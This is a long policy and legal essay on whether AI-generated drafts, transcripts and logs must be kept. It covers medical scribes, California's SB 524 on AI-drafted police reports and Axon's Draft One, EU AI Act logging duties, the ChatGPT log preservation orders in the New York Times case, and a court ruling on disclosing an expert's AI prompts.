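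The remaining objection is that keeping drafts clutters the record. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, argues that "excess AI artifacts muddy" a clinical note that doctors need to read quickly. This is a good reason to keep drafts and transcripts out of the chart doctors work from, but a weak reason not to store them somewhere else.

### What deletion costs

A hospital that deletes transcripts cannot test its own scribe on real visits. According to IPCSG, Goodman and Morgan found a lack of peer-reviewed studies from real visits that measured how often scribes invent facts and whether doctors notice. In their hypothetical example of a smooth summary that loses important details, a patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side", hurts to the touch and does not get worse with movement. The draft records musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The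 patient's description could have suggested shingles without a rash, but a later doctor who reads only the note would not know about it.

*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) cites a study by Reddy and colleagues that compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by humans across five standardized primary care visits. The human notes scored higher for thoroughness, organization and usefulness. Standardized visits can show which tools are weak, but a hospital also needs to know how a tool performs with its own patients, accents and noisy rooms.

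Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the AI draft and signed note into referrals, orders and later AI summaries. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it, and other software may summarize the incomplete note. Researchers need the early versions to trace such an error because the later ones all repeat the omission.

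The draft also helps assign responsibility. Foley & Lardner expect liability to depend often on whether the organization required meaningful human review before the text entered the record. Keeping each draft with its signed note would provide some evidence of that review. Comparing the two can also show that a doctor did not introduce an error, as it would for the penicillin entry, though the doctor would still be responsible for signing the note. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that scribes' hard-to-detect mistakes could lead to lawsuits. A hospital that deletes everything to avoid litigation may therefore lack the evidence to defend itself against such a suit.

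Even a full archive would not reveal every error. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes "hallucinated compliance", in which the note includes a standard item that nobody discussed or performed. A transcript can show that a conversation about smoking was invented, but it is less helpful for detecting an invented physical exam, because a doctor may listen to a patient's lungs without speaking.

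Some vendors keep the material that hospitals delete. According to IPCSG, AI companies that retain transcripts and audio with names removed are collecting clinical conversations for future products. A hospital that deletes its copies then has less evidence than the vendor about how well the scribe works. Research by Gerke and Simon, cited by Misrai and colleagues, found no common standard for how vendors handle audio, transcripts and notes. Foley & Lardner advise hospitals to settle ownership, permitted uses and deletion in the contract.

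### Keeping drafts outside the chart

Lawyers have proposed a middle course between deleting all AI material and putting all of it in the chart. Alaap Shah of Epstein Becker Green recommends sorting the material into three groups. Content that a clinician has reviewed goes into the medical record. Advisory material and drafts fall under a retention policy. System logs and confidence scores go into technical files separate from the clinical note. For borderline items, Shah's colleague Flynn asks whether the output materially informed or documented a clinical decision.

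In Marsh's case, the signed note would go into the chart, the draft and transcript would fall under the retention policy, and the technical files would hold the scribe's version number. The doctors who treat her would have a short note to read, while an investigator would know where to look for the rest. But the files would need a shared visit number, or nobody could match the draft to the note months later. Under Flynn's test, an item could also move from one group to another. If the doctor had relied on the transcript to choose a drug, there would be a case for including the transcript in the record.

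The scheme does not set a retention period, so a hospital that deletes drafts after two weeks and one that keeps them for ten years could both be following it. Kuhn notes that recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata may all become relevant in litigation even when they are stored outside the clinical record.

Goodman and Morgan suggest several ways to make keeping transcripts less risky, according to IPCSG. A hospital could permanently remove the details that link a transcript to a patient and doctor. It could use transcripts only for quality improvement, which may shield them from discovery. For transcripts that researchers can still link to individuals, legislators might need to create new protections, such as a period when malpractice lawyers cannot obtain them. Removing the link would solve much of the liability problem and still let researchers count errors, but nobody could then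 use the transcript to correct Marsh's chart.

Misrai and colleagues would keep the link in a protected form. The hospital would delete the audio after a short period, for instance once the doctor has checked the transcript, and keep a *pseudonymized* transcript, with a code in place of the patient's name. Reviewers independent of the doctor's managers would compare a sample of transcripts with the medical guidelines in force on the day of the visit. The hospital would not use the findings to discipline doctors, because doctors who fear punishment may start saying things just for the recording. Misrai and colleagues interpret European data protection law as permitting this with a valid legal basis and safeguards. They also warn that software for evaluating clinicians would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. They present the plan as a proposal to test, and nobody has yet shown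 that it makes patients safer.

Until such evidence exists, the strongest case is for keeping the AI draft outside the working chart, linked to the signed note. The draft repeats much of what the chart already holds, so it usually adds less private material than a transcript, and Irvine's experience shows that researchers can learn from such drafts. A hospital could keep recordings and full transcripts, which are more intrusive, briefly for every visit and longer for a sample of patients who agree. That would be enough to measure the scribe's error rate.

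The brief period needs to be long enough for patients to find mistakes. Marsh asked for her correction on May 2, 60 days after the visit. Under a 14-day rule like UCLA Health's, the hospital would have deleted the transcript showing that she was talking about her brother in mid-March. Under a 90-day rule, the transcript would still exist when she asked, but the hospital would delete it around June 1, a month before its deadline to answer her. A hospital that wants to decide such requests on the evidence should stop the deletion as soon as a patient disputes the note.

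## What must police keep when AI drafts a report?

US law leaves hospitals largely free to delete an AI scribe's draft, but since January 2026 California has required police to keep the first draft of any report that AI helped to write. Police reports strongly influence criminal cases. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the law, told legislators that prosecutors rely almost entirely on these reports when filing charges and do no investigation of their own. *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, includes the association's letter.

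### Software that discarded its drafts

Draft One is a report-writing program from Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model drafts the report's narrative from the transcript. The draft has bracketed gaps for facts that nobody said aloud. The officer fills these in, corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and enters the report into the department's records system.

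In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on public records from police agencies and Axon's manuals. It found that the program saved neither the AI's draft nor any later version. An officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. Axon's logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not who wrote which words. Some departments could not list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for that wording.

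Axon chose not to keep the AI's drafts. At a roundtable, someone asked one of its product managers whether anyone could later tell the AI's text from the officer's. The manager replied, "So we don't store the original draft and that's by design," and explained that Axon did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Prosecutors have to give the defense certain evidence, but they cannot hand over a draft that no longer exists. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version either.

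The comparison to a word processor works for an officer's own rewording, but there the officer is the only author. EFF answered that a Draft One report has two authors, the company's software and the officer, so the unedited draft is a separate record from the edited one.

Without the AI's draft, a defense lawyer can compare the report with the recording but cannot tell whether the officer chose the wording or accepted it from the software. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) gives the example of a report that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. The report's version could justify a search or a shooting. As EFF pointed out in December 2025, an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and this would be hard to disprove. An officer who really did overlook the software's mistake would also have trouble proving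 it.

Carefully reading the finished report does not make up for the missing draft. SmarterArticles describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, who gave 80 police reports to 92 experienced supervisors. Officers had written 20 of the reports with Draft One, and the supervisors, whose review is supposed to catch the software's errors, did not know which. They rated those 20 as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they did no better than chance at picking out the AI-assisted reports.

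### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The State of California's *Penal Code section 13663* contains these rules for a report that AI wrote in full or in part:

- The report must name each AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The notice can go on every page or in the body of the text.
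- The officer who prepared the report must sign it, verifying that they reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage that went into the report.
- No draft counts as the officer's statement. Only the official report does.
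- The vendor may use the agency's information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, although it may also access the data to fix problems and improve accuracy.

The law defines the first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". This is close to the original output, and the official report, the final version the officer signs, is the displayed version. The police agency must keep both, so it is in breach if Axon's software fails to save a draft.

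The rule about statements protects the officer in cross-examination, where lawyers often confront a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts their testimony. If an AI draft gives the wrong color for a car and the officer corrects it before signing, a lawyer should not be able to present the wrong color as the officer's earlier account. The rule does not make the draft secret or bar it from court, so the lawyer could presumably still use it to show what the software wrote and what the officer changed.

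The law covers programs that draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which opposed the bill, warned that officers might break the rules by using a spell-checker. That seems unlikely, since a spell-checker does not draft a narrative.

The section does not give defendants a separate right to see the draft, so their access depends on the general rules about evidence in criminal cases. It also sets no penalty for losing a draft and gives judges no instructions on what to do when one is lost.

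### The early bill would have kept every change

Senator Jesse Arreguín's original bill went much further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as introduced that February, would have required agencies to keep every draft made before the final report. It would also have required the program to keep every change the officer made, and the audit trail to name anyone who changed the text. The California Legislature's amended version in April still had the rules on drafts and changes.

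By late June, legislators had narrowed the retention duty to the first draft. The audit trail requirements took longer to settle. The summary in the committee's July analysis lists only the user and the footage, but the bill text printed later in the same document also includes "the person who made any changes to a report". The September version and the law both omit that item.

Even an official source can give readers the wrong version of the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote on the September text, reprints letters about earlier versions. In those letters, the public defenders describe a log of who made changes, and the peace officers' association objects to keeping "all drafts". The law requires neither, but BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, includes the names of people who made changes in the required audit trail,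 and Sam Bent's *California Forces Police to Disclose AI-Written Reports* says departments must retain all drafts. The law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) makes a smaller error. It says the notice goes on every page and omits the alternative of putting it in the body of the report.

The narrower rule works well enough when an officer generates one draft, edits it and signs, because anyone can compare the first draft with the signed report and see every difference. It works less well when a second person is involved, such as a sergeant who reviews the report and asks for a stronger sentence or types one in. The comparison then shows the new words but not who requested or wrote them. The early bill's log would have recorded the sergeant's name.

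The police association also objected to the cost of storing drafts and keeping an audit trail. The Assembly's fiscal analysis estimated that the narrower bill might cost roughly 600 agencies more than $150,000 in total, or about $250 each at that figure, mostly for writing policies and checking software. That estimate does not show what a full history of changes would have cost, but text takes up very little space compared with the video these agencies already store.

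### Utah and the states without a rule

Utah acted before California but requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect on May 7, 2025, and requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. A report written with AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. SB 180 does not require the agency to keep a draft or to log which recording the software used. A defense lawyer in Utah may therefore learn that AI contributed to a report but have no way to find out what it contributed.

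According to SmarterArticles, an AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, said an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television during the call. Under SB 180, the department could correct the text, sign the certification and keep no copy of the AI's draft. In California, it would have to keep the draft. Any reviewer would catch this mistake, but the same rules apply to plausible ones, which a reviewer is likely to miss.

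A follow-up bill failed in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish their AI policies and say which of the software's safeguards they had turned on, but not to keep drafts. Under the bill, an agency's failure to comply would not have kept evidence out of court. The Senate passed it 28–0, but on March 6 the House struck its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

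EFF predicted at the end of 2025 that many more states would follow Utah and California. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a guide for police leaders from the research organization CNA, compares the AI laws of California, Texas, Colorado and Utah, and lists draft retention only for California. Wyoming had no specific rule on drafts or disclosure in August 2026, when three of its police departments were testing AI for reports and evidence. In Michigan, a small but growing number of departments had started using AI for reports by September, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026), and the Wayne County prosecutor was urging caution.

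Prosecutors can also act without a new law. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI. This avoids the question of whether police must keep AI drafts, as long as officers comply and the office can recognize the reports of those who don't.

### What Draft One keeps now

When California's bill became law, Draft One could not meet its requirements. The public defenders had assured legislators that it already could if agencies adjusted the settings. After the signing, EFF said that Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. Axon built a retention feature and scheduled its release for December 2025, weeks before the deadline.

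According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on May 18, the setting that retains the AI's original draft is off by default. Axon's reason is that agencies should first update their policies and retention schedules. This is sensible in a state with no retention rule, but a California agency that leaves the setting off will break the law with the first report it drafts using Draft One.

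Once an administrator turns retention on, Draft One saves the AI's text as it was before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing. It does not save the edited versions, the headers and footers that the agency adds, or any deliberate mistakes. Agencies can have Draft One add absurd sentences to a draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Leaving these sentences out of the saved text is helpful because a lawyer might otherwise mistake them for AI errors.

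The officer's own contributions are harder to recover. Before generating a draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details, which Draft One works into the narrative. Axon encourages officers to think of these notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". They may be the only words in the process that are entirely the officer's, but neither the system nor its logs store them. The audit trail shows only whether the officer provided any. California's law does not mention such notes.

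Several deletion settings could also put an agency in breach:

| Event | What happens to the saved draft | Does this fit California's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency deletes the footage and has linked drafts to it | Draft One deletes the draft once all the linked footage is gone | Only if the report is gone too |
| A report in Axon's records system is expunged | Draft One deletes the draft | Yes, because the agency no longer keeps the report |
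| The agency seals a whole incident | The draft stays, hidden under the seal | Yes |
| The agency seals part of an incident and redacts the narrative | Draft One deletes the whole draft | Probably not, because the report still exists |

The first row applies to agencies that use Draft One with another company's records system. Suppose such an agency keeps footage of minor incidents for two years and reports for ten. If its drafts were linked to footage, it would have the report but not the draft for the last eight of those years. Axon warns agencies in this position not to use the setting. It also advises them to download any draft they want to keep before a partial seal.

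The logs have improved since EFF's investigation. An agency can now produce a report of all its Draft One use, and the audit trail records when someone generates, downloads or deletes a draft or changes the retention settings. The trail also names the officer and the recordings, as California requires. Anyone with permission to generate reports in Axon's evidence system can download the originals.

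Axon's default wording does not meet California's other rules. In it, the officer acknowledges using Draft One and states a belief that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", but the law requires officers to verify that the facts are true and correct. It also omits the sentence that California prescribes. Agencies can write their own wording and insert a notice automatically, but officers can delete the notice. In Axon's evidence system, an officer can also copy up to half of a draft in small pieces before the program asks for a signature. A California agency therefore has to check the notice and signature in the finished report, wherever it stores the report.

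### Are agencies complying?

There is little public evidence either way. KVPR (2025), a public radio station, reported in October that police in Fresno were using Draft One and that departments were preparing for the new law. In December, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department summarized the rules for its staff in *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) and told them to expect a formal policy. The California Highway Patrol had told legislators that it did not use AI for reports.

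These sources show that agencies knew about the law, but not how many turned on draft retention. The July 2026 guide by Felix and colleagues advises police leaders to prepare their records for legal scrutiny, but it gives no compliance figures for California and no case in which a saved draft affected the outcome. EFF promised to monitor compliance, but no results have been published. The argument that keeping drafts helps defendants is strong, but it is not yet supported by any record of courts using them.

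### One report, three drafts

Even an agency that has turned on retention may not be keeping the right draft. In an invented case, Officer Tully is called to a hardware store, where a clerk accuses a customer named Cole of trying to steal a drill. Tully tells Cole what the clerk saw, and Cole says "Yeah." He could be confessing or just showing that he is listening. EFF raised this ambiguity in its investigation. Tully makes no arrest, and by default Draft One is unavailable for arrests and felonies. Tully then uses Draft One to generate a draft and has it redo the draft twice.

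| Step | End of the narrative |
|---|---|
| 1. Tully generates a draft | I told Cole that the clerk saw him put a drill in his bag. Cole said, "Yeah." |
| 2. Tully selects "Longer" | I told Cole that the clerk saw him put a drill in his bag. Cole admitted taking the drill. |
| 3. Tully selects "Add details" and types that Cole seemed nervous | I told Cole that the clerk saw him put a drill in his bag. Cole admitted taking the drill. He appeared nervous. |
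| 4. Tully inserts the third draft, adds a sentence and signs | I told Cole that the clerk saw him put a drill in his bag. Cole admitted taking the drill. He appeared nervous. I returned the drill to the clerk. |

California's law requires the agency to keep the initial narrative from step 1, which contains nothing from Tully's notes. The agency must also keep the audit trail for as long as it keeps the signed report. It can discard the second and third drafts and the typed note.

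Axon defines the original draft as the initial version that the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. When an officer generates only one draft, the initial version and the inserted version are the same text. In Tully's case, the initial version is the first draft and the inserted version is the third. It is unclear from Axon's guide whether the program saves one of these or all three drafts. If it saves only the third, the agency lacks the draft that the law requires, even though it has turned on the feature meant for this law.

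The choice also changes who seems to have written what. A lawyer who compares one saved draft with the signed report would reach these conclusions:

| Sentence in the signed report | Actual source | If only the first draft survives | If only the third draft survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole admitted taking the drill. | The AI | Tully seems to have added it | The AI wrote it |
| He appeared nervous. | Tully's note, reworded by the AI | Tully seems to have added it | The AI seems to have made it up |
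| I returned the drill to the clerk. | Tully | Tully added it | Tully added it |

If police keep only the first draft, Tully appears to have turned Cole's vague "Yeah" into a confession, although the software did it. If they keep only the third, nobody learns that the software first reported Cole's answer accurately, and the remark about nerves looks invented, because a program that works from audio cannot see a nervous face. The audit trail would show that Tully supplied some details, but not which ones. The recording establishes what Cole said, but not how the report came to call it an admission.

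The early bill would have preserved all three drafts, which would have shown that Tully did not invent the confession, but it did not clearly cover the typed note. If Tully had typed the note before generating anything, as Axon recommends, an agency could argue that no draft was "produced solely by artificial intelligence", as the law's definition requires, and that it had nothing to keep. That reading would exempt a large share of reports and defeat the law's purpose. It makes more sense to read "solely" as distinguishing text the software composed from text an officer has since edited.

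An agency can check what its software keeps without waiting for a court to find out. It can run Tully's steps on a test recording, download the saved original and see which draft it is. If the first draft is missing, officers will need to save it by hand before they select "Longer".

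## What do AI laws and courts require AI companies to keep?

California's police law requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft even if no one has asked for it. Few rules for AI companies go that far. The European Union's AI Act requires some systems to keep automatic logs, but it does not clearly cover the original text of an edited output. In the United States, the main duty comes from litigation, and it mostly forbids companies from destroying records they already have.

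### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to *high-risk* systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or identifies them from a distance by their faces, as well as AI safety components in products such as machinery. The property company's letter-writing tool would not normally count as high-risk. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic develop, require technical documentation but not an archive of the models' answers.

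Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping its maker monitor it after sale, and helping the organization that uses it monitor how it runs.

Article 19 covers log storage by the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and Article 26(6) covers log storage by the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system in its work. Each must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that minimum.

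None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Guidance that gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties is out of date. The 2024 text exempted most systems already on the market at the start date, unless their design later changed significantly.

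### Is the text before an edit an "event"?

In an invented case, a warehouse company uses a language model to assess job applications, which makes the system high-risk. The model writes of one applicant, Jonas Weber: "Strong match. A 14-month gap in employment, spent caring for a parent. Invite to interview." A guardrail that removes family details deletes the words "spent caring for a parent". The recruiter sees an unexplained gap and rejects Weber. The system's log could record this in at least three ways:

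| What the log contains | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The system assessed Weber's application at 9:14 a.m. | That an assessment took place |
| The same, and the guardrail removed family details | That a rewriting step changed the text, and under which rule |
| The same, with the text before and after the change | That the change removed the reason for the gap |

The Act does not define "event", so which log is enough depends on the wording and purpose of Article 12. The purpose supports keeping the fullest log. A guardrail that deletes the explanation for every career break could put people who care for relatives at a disadvantage, and the Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a risk. An investigator with the second log would see thousands of routine privacy edits and no sign of this possible harm.

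The wording of the EU AI Act suggests that its logging rules don't generally require companies to keep an AI's original output. The Act requires logs of events, and a log can record that a guardrail acted without storing the words it removed. Where legislators wanted content recorded, they specified it. Article 12(3) lists what remote biometric identification systems must record at a minimum, including the input data that led to a match, but the Act has no such list for hiring software. This doesn't prove that text never has to be kept, since the list is a minimum for one kind of system, but it makes it hard to read a general duty to keep original outputs into the Act.

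The first log seems to record too little, because a guardrail's intervention is plainly relevant to monitoring the system. The second log is probably defensible for most edits, but a provider that already knows its guardrail can change the meaning of an assessment would find it harder to justify.

A technical standard could settle whether companies need to record the original text behind an edit. Under the Act, companies that follow an officially recognized standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Its stated scope is how to log events, for use alongside a company's risk management, which suggests that each company will still decide whether to record the original text.

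Even if "event" includes text, Article 12 concerns what the system records automatically, so it might not cover a recruiter who copies the assessment into an email and rewrites it there. A company also has to keep only the logs it controls. If the warehouse company buys its model from one supplier and its guardrail from another, a supplier that is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring system may hold the only copy of the original output.

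### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The largest dispute over stored AI outputs began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organizations joined later. They accuse the companies of building AI systems from millions of news articles without permission (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI argues that training on published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. What ChatGPT told its users matters to both arguments, and OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations.

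On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This included chats users chose to delete and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered free and most paid ChatGPT accounts. It also covered developers using OpenAI's programming interface, whose data the company had previously kept for 30 days. Business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

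Within days, Wang refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to weigh the burden. OpenAI then went to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If that is right, a researcher who counted copied articles only in the chats users kept would find too few.

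The general duty lasted about four and a half months. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that it ended as of September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on October 9. OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, describes as those the Times had flagged.

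### Why the plaintiffs wanted ordinary conversations too

OpenAI and the news organizations also fought over handing over logs, which is a separate step from preserving them. The news organizations asked in July 2025 for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, and they accepted. But in October, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) objected in a court filing that December, and Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026.

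According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI held them legally. The smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a court order restricting use of the material gave enough protection. Stein also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome method. Conversations with no trace of the plaintiffs' articles were relevant too, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defense.

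Estimating how often a model copies text, invents facts or gives dangerous advice requires a sample of original outputs that includes answers the filter left unchanged. A company might save the original only when a filter changes something, since those are the cases people argue about. It would then know how many answers the filter caught, but could not examine the ones it missed.

OpenAI's proposed search would also have made the plaintiffs depend on OpenAI's choice of search terms, with no way to check what those terms missed. Anyone investigating an AI company's edits would have the same problem if the company handed over only the edits its own software had flagged.

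### The logs from before the filter

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and news articles. Wang left the detailed reasons for a later opinion, but a hypothetical example shows why such logs are valuable evidence. Suppose a chatbot reproduced an article in one of every 10,000 answers before its maker added a filter, and in one of every million afterward. Then 88 million earlier answers would contain about 8,800 copies and 88 million later ones about 88, so a court that saw only the later logs could conclude that copying was a rare accident.

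In this order, "before the filter" means before the date the new filter came into use. The 88 million outputs are older answers that the filter never processed, so it created no difference between the original output and the version users saw. The order is therefore not a ruling that companies must keep the text a filter removes.

Once a filter is running, the model may still produce the article while the user sees a refusal or a shortened answer. A log made before filtering contains the article, while one made afterward contains only what the user saw. The later log would therefore suggest that the model no longer reproduces the article, when the filter may only be preventing users from seeing it. The earlier log is far better evidence for a publisher trying to prove what a model has memorized, but the later log is the one to use for counting how many readers received the article without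 paying.

### What happens when evidence is gone

On July 9, 2026, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck report that the request relies partly on testimony by an OpenAI employee, which the plaintiffs say contradicts the company's earlier statements. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for obtaining the evidence, among other penalties. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In March, Wang had put off deciding an earlier sanctions request, and by early December there was no public report of a ruling on the July one.

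In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. A lawyer's threatening letter or a serious accident can trigger it. From then on, the party must suspend routine deletion of relevant material, usually with a litigation hold. The duty comes from judges' decisions, and Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, rewritten in 2015, governs what a court may do if electronic information is lost anyway.

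The rule applies only if the party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore it or replace it from another source. The court's powers then depend on what else it finds:

- If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm.
- If the party meant to keep the information from the other side, the court may presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

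Suppose the tenant's burst valve leads to a federal lawsuit, and the property company's software deletes drafts after 30 days. The company knows on Wednesday that the burst valve injured the tenant, but nobody switches off the deletion. A month later, the draft with the model's warning to turn the heater off is gone. If the model's supplier still has a copy, the tenant's lawyer can get it there, and the court has no reason to act under Rule 37(e). Asking the model the same question again would not replace the draft, because a model can answer differently each time and the supplier may have changed it since.

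If no copy exists, the judge might let the tenant tell the jury that the company lost the drafts. The judge could tell the jury to assume the drafts were damaging only after finding that Ruiz or someone else at the company let them be lost in order to deprive the tenant of them. Even gross carelessness would not be enough. If the software had deleted the drafts before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, the company would not have breached any duty under this rule.

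To get the harshest penalties under Rule 37(e) for the deleted logs, the news organizations would also have to prove intent, not just that OpenAI deleted conversations after they sued. Other parts of Rule 37 cover the accusation about hidden search tools, because it concerns information that OpenAI allegedly had and withheld.

According to the official notes to the 2015 version of Rule 37(e), a duty to keep information under a statute does not necessarily mean a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit. A company that deleted its AI Act logs after three months could therefore owe a fine in Europe without having violated Rule 37(e).

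### The expert's missing prompts

A ruling in Connecticut brings US law closer to requiring people to create a record, at least for expert witnesses. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing companies connected with Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert is Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the companies' documents for ones she should read. In testimony, she described this as using "AI as a sieve".

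The defendants wanted the prompts, the instructions that told the model what to look for. CLF had told them in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, according to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) by the legal research company Minerva26. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any prompts that Oreskes or the team had used for the report. According to the law firm Dechert, CLF could instead state under oath that none existed. CLF objected that the order demanded material that did not exist, as E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reported, and District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold.

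Oliver rejected every objection in *Conservation Law Foundation, Inc. v. Equilon Enterprises LLC*, No. 3:21-cv-933, document 1032. Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), a post on a website devoted to Shell, dates the 13-page decision to November 20 and links to the court's copy. The Conservation Law Foundation has until December 18 to comply.

Farrish had treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, which the other side may ask about. Oliver also held that prompts used to choose the expert's documents are part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Federal Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to state the opinions and "the basis and reasons for them", so these prompts belong in the report even if the other side doesn't ask for them.

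The reasoning applies to searches, since a search can shape an expert's opinion. If a prompt asks for documents about "sea-level rise", the model may miss a memo that mentions only "higher storm tides". Oreskes could read every selected document carefully and never learn of the memo. The prompt determines which documents the expert sees, even though it doesn't change their text, much as the choice among three candidate answers determined what the tenant read.

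The ruling gives less guidance on AI drafts. Nobody established that ChatGPT wrote Oreskes's conclusions, and the federal rules generally protect drafts of an expert's report from disclosure. An expert might therefore have to disclose the prompts used to select the evidence but not a draft report that a model wrote from that evidence. Other judges are also free to disagree with Oliver.

### Creating a record and not destroying one

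CLF's position shows why it matters whether a rule requires creating a record or only forbids destroying one. A party can't preserve a prompt that no system saved, but if it must state the basis of an expert's opinion, it needs to have recorded the prompt at the time. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert's AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that failing to preserve or disclose AI materials can lead a court to exclude the expert. Oliver's decision, as reported, orders disclosure but does not exclude Oreskes.

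The rules differ most when a company's system produced an original output and never stored it:

| Rule | Position of someone who never stored the original |
|---|---|
| California's law on police reports | In breach, because the agency must keep the first draft |
| Article 12 of the AI Act | In breach only if the text counts as an event that the log must capture |
| The May 2025 order to OpenAI | Unaffected, like the customers with zero data retention |
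| Rule 37(e) | Usually safe if the practice began before anyone expected a lawsuit |
| The expert-prompts ruling | Cannot fully state the basis of the opinion, if the missing text is a prompt that selected documents |

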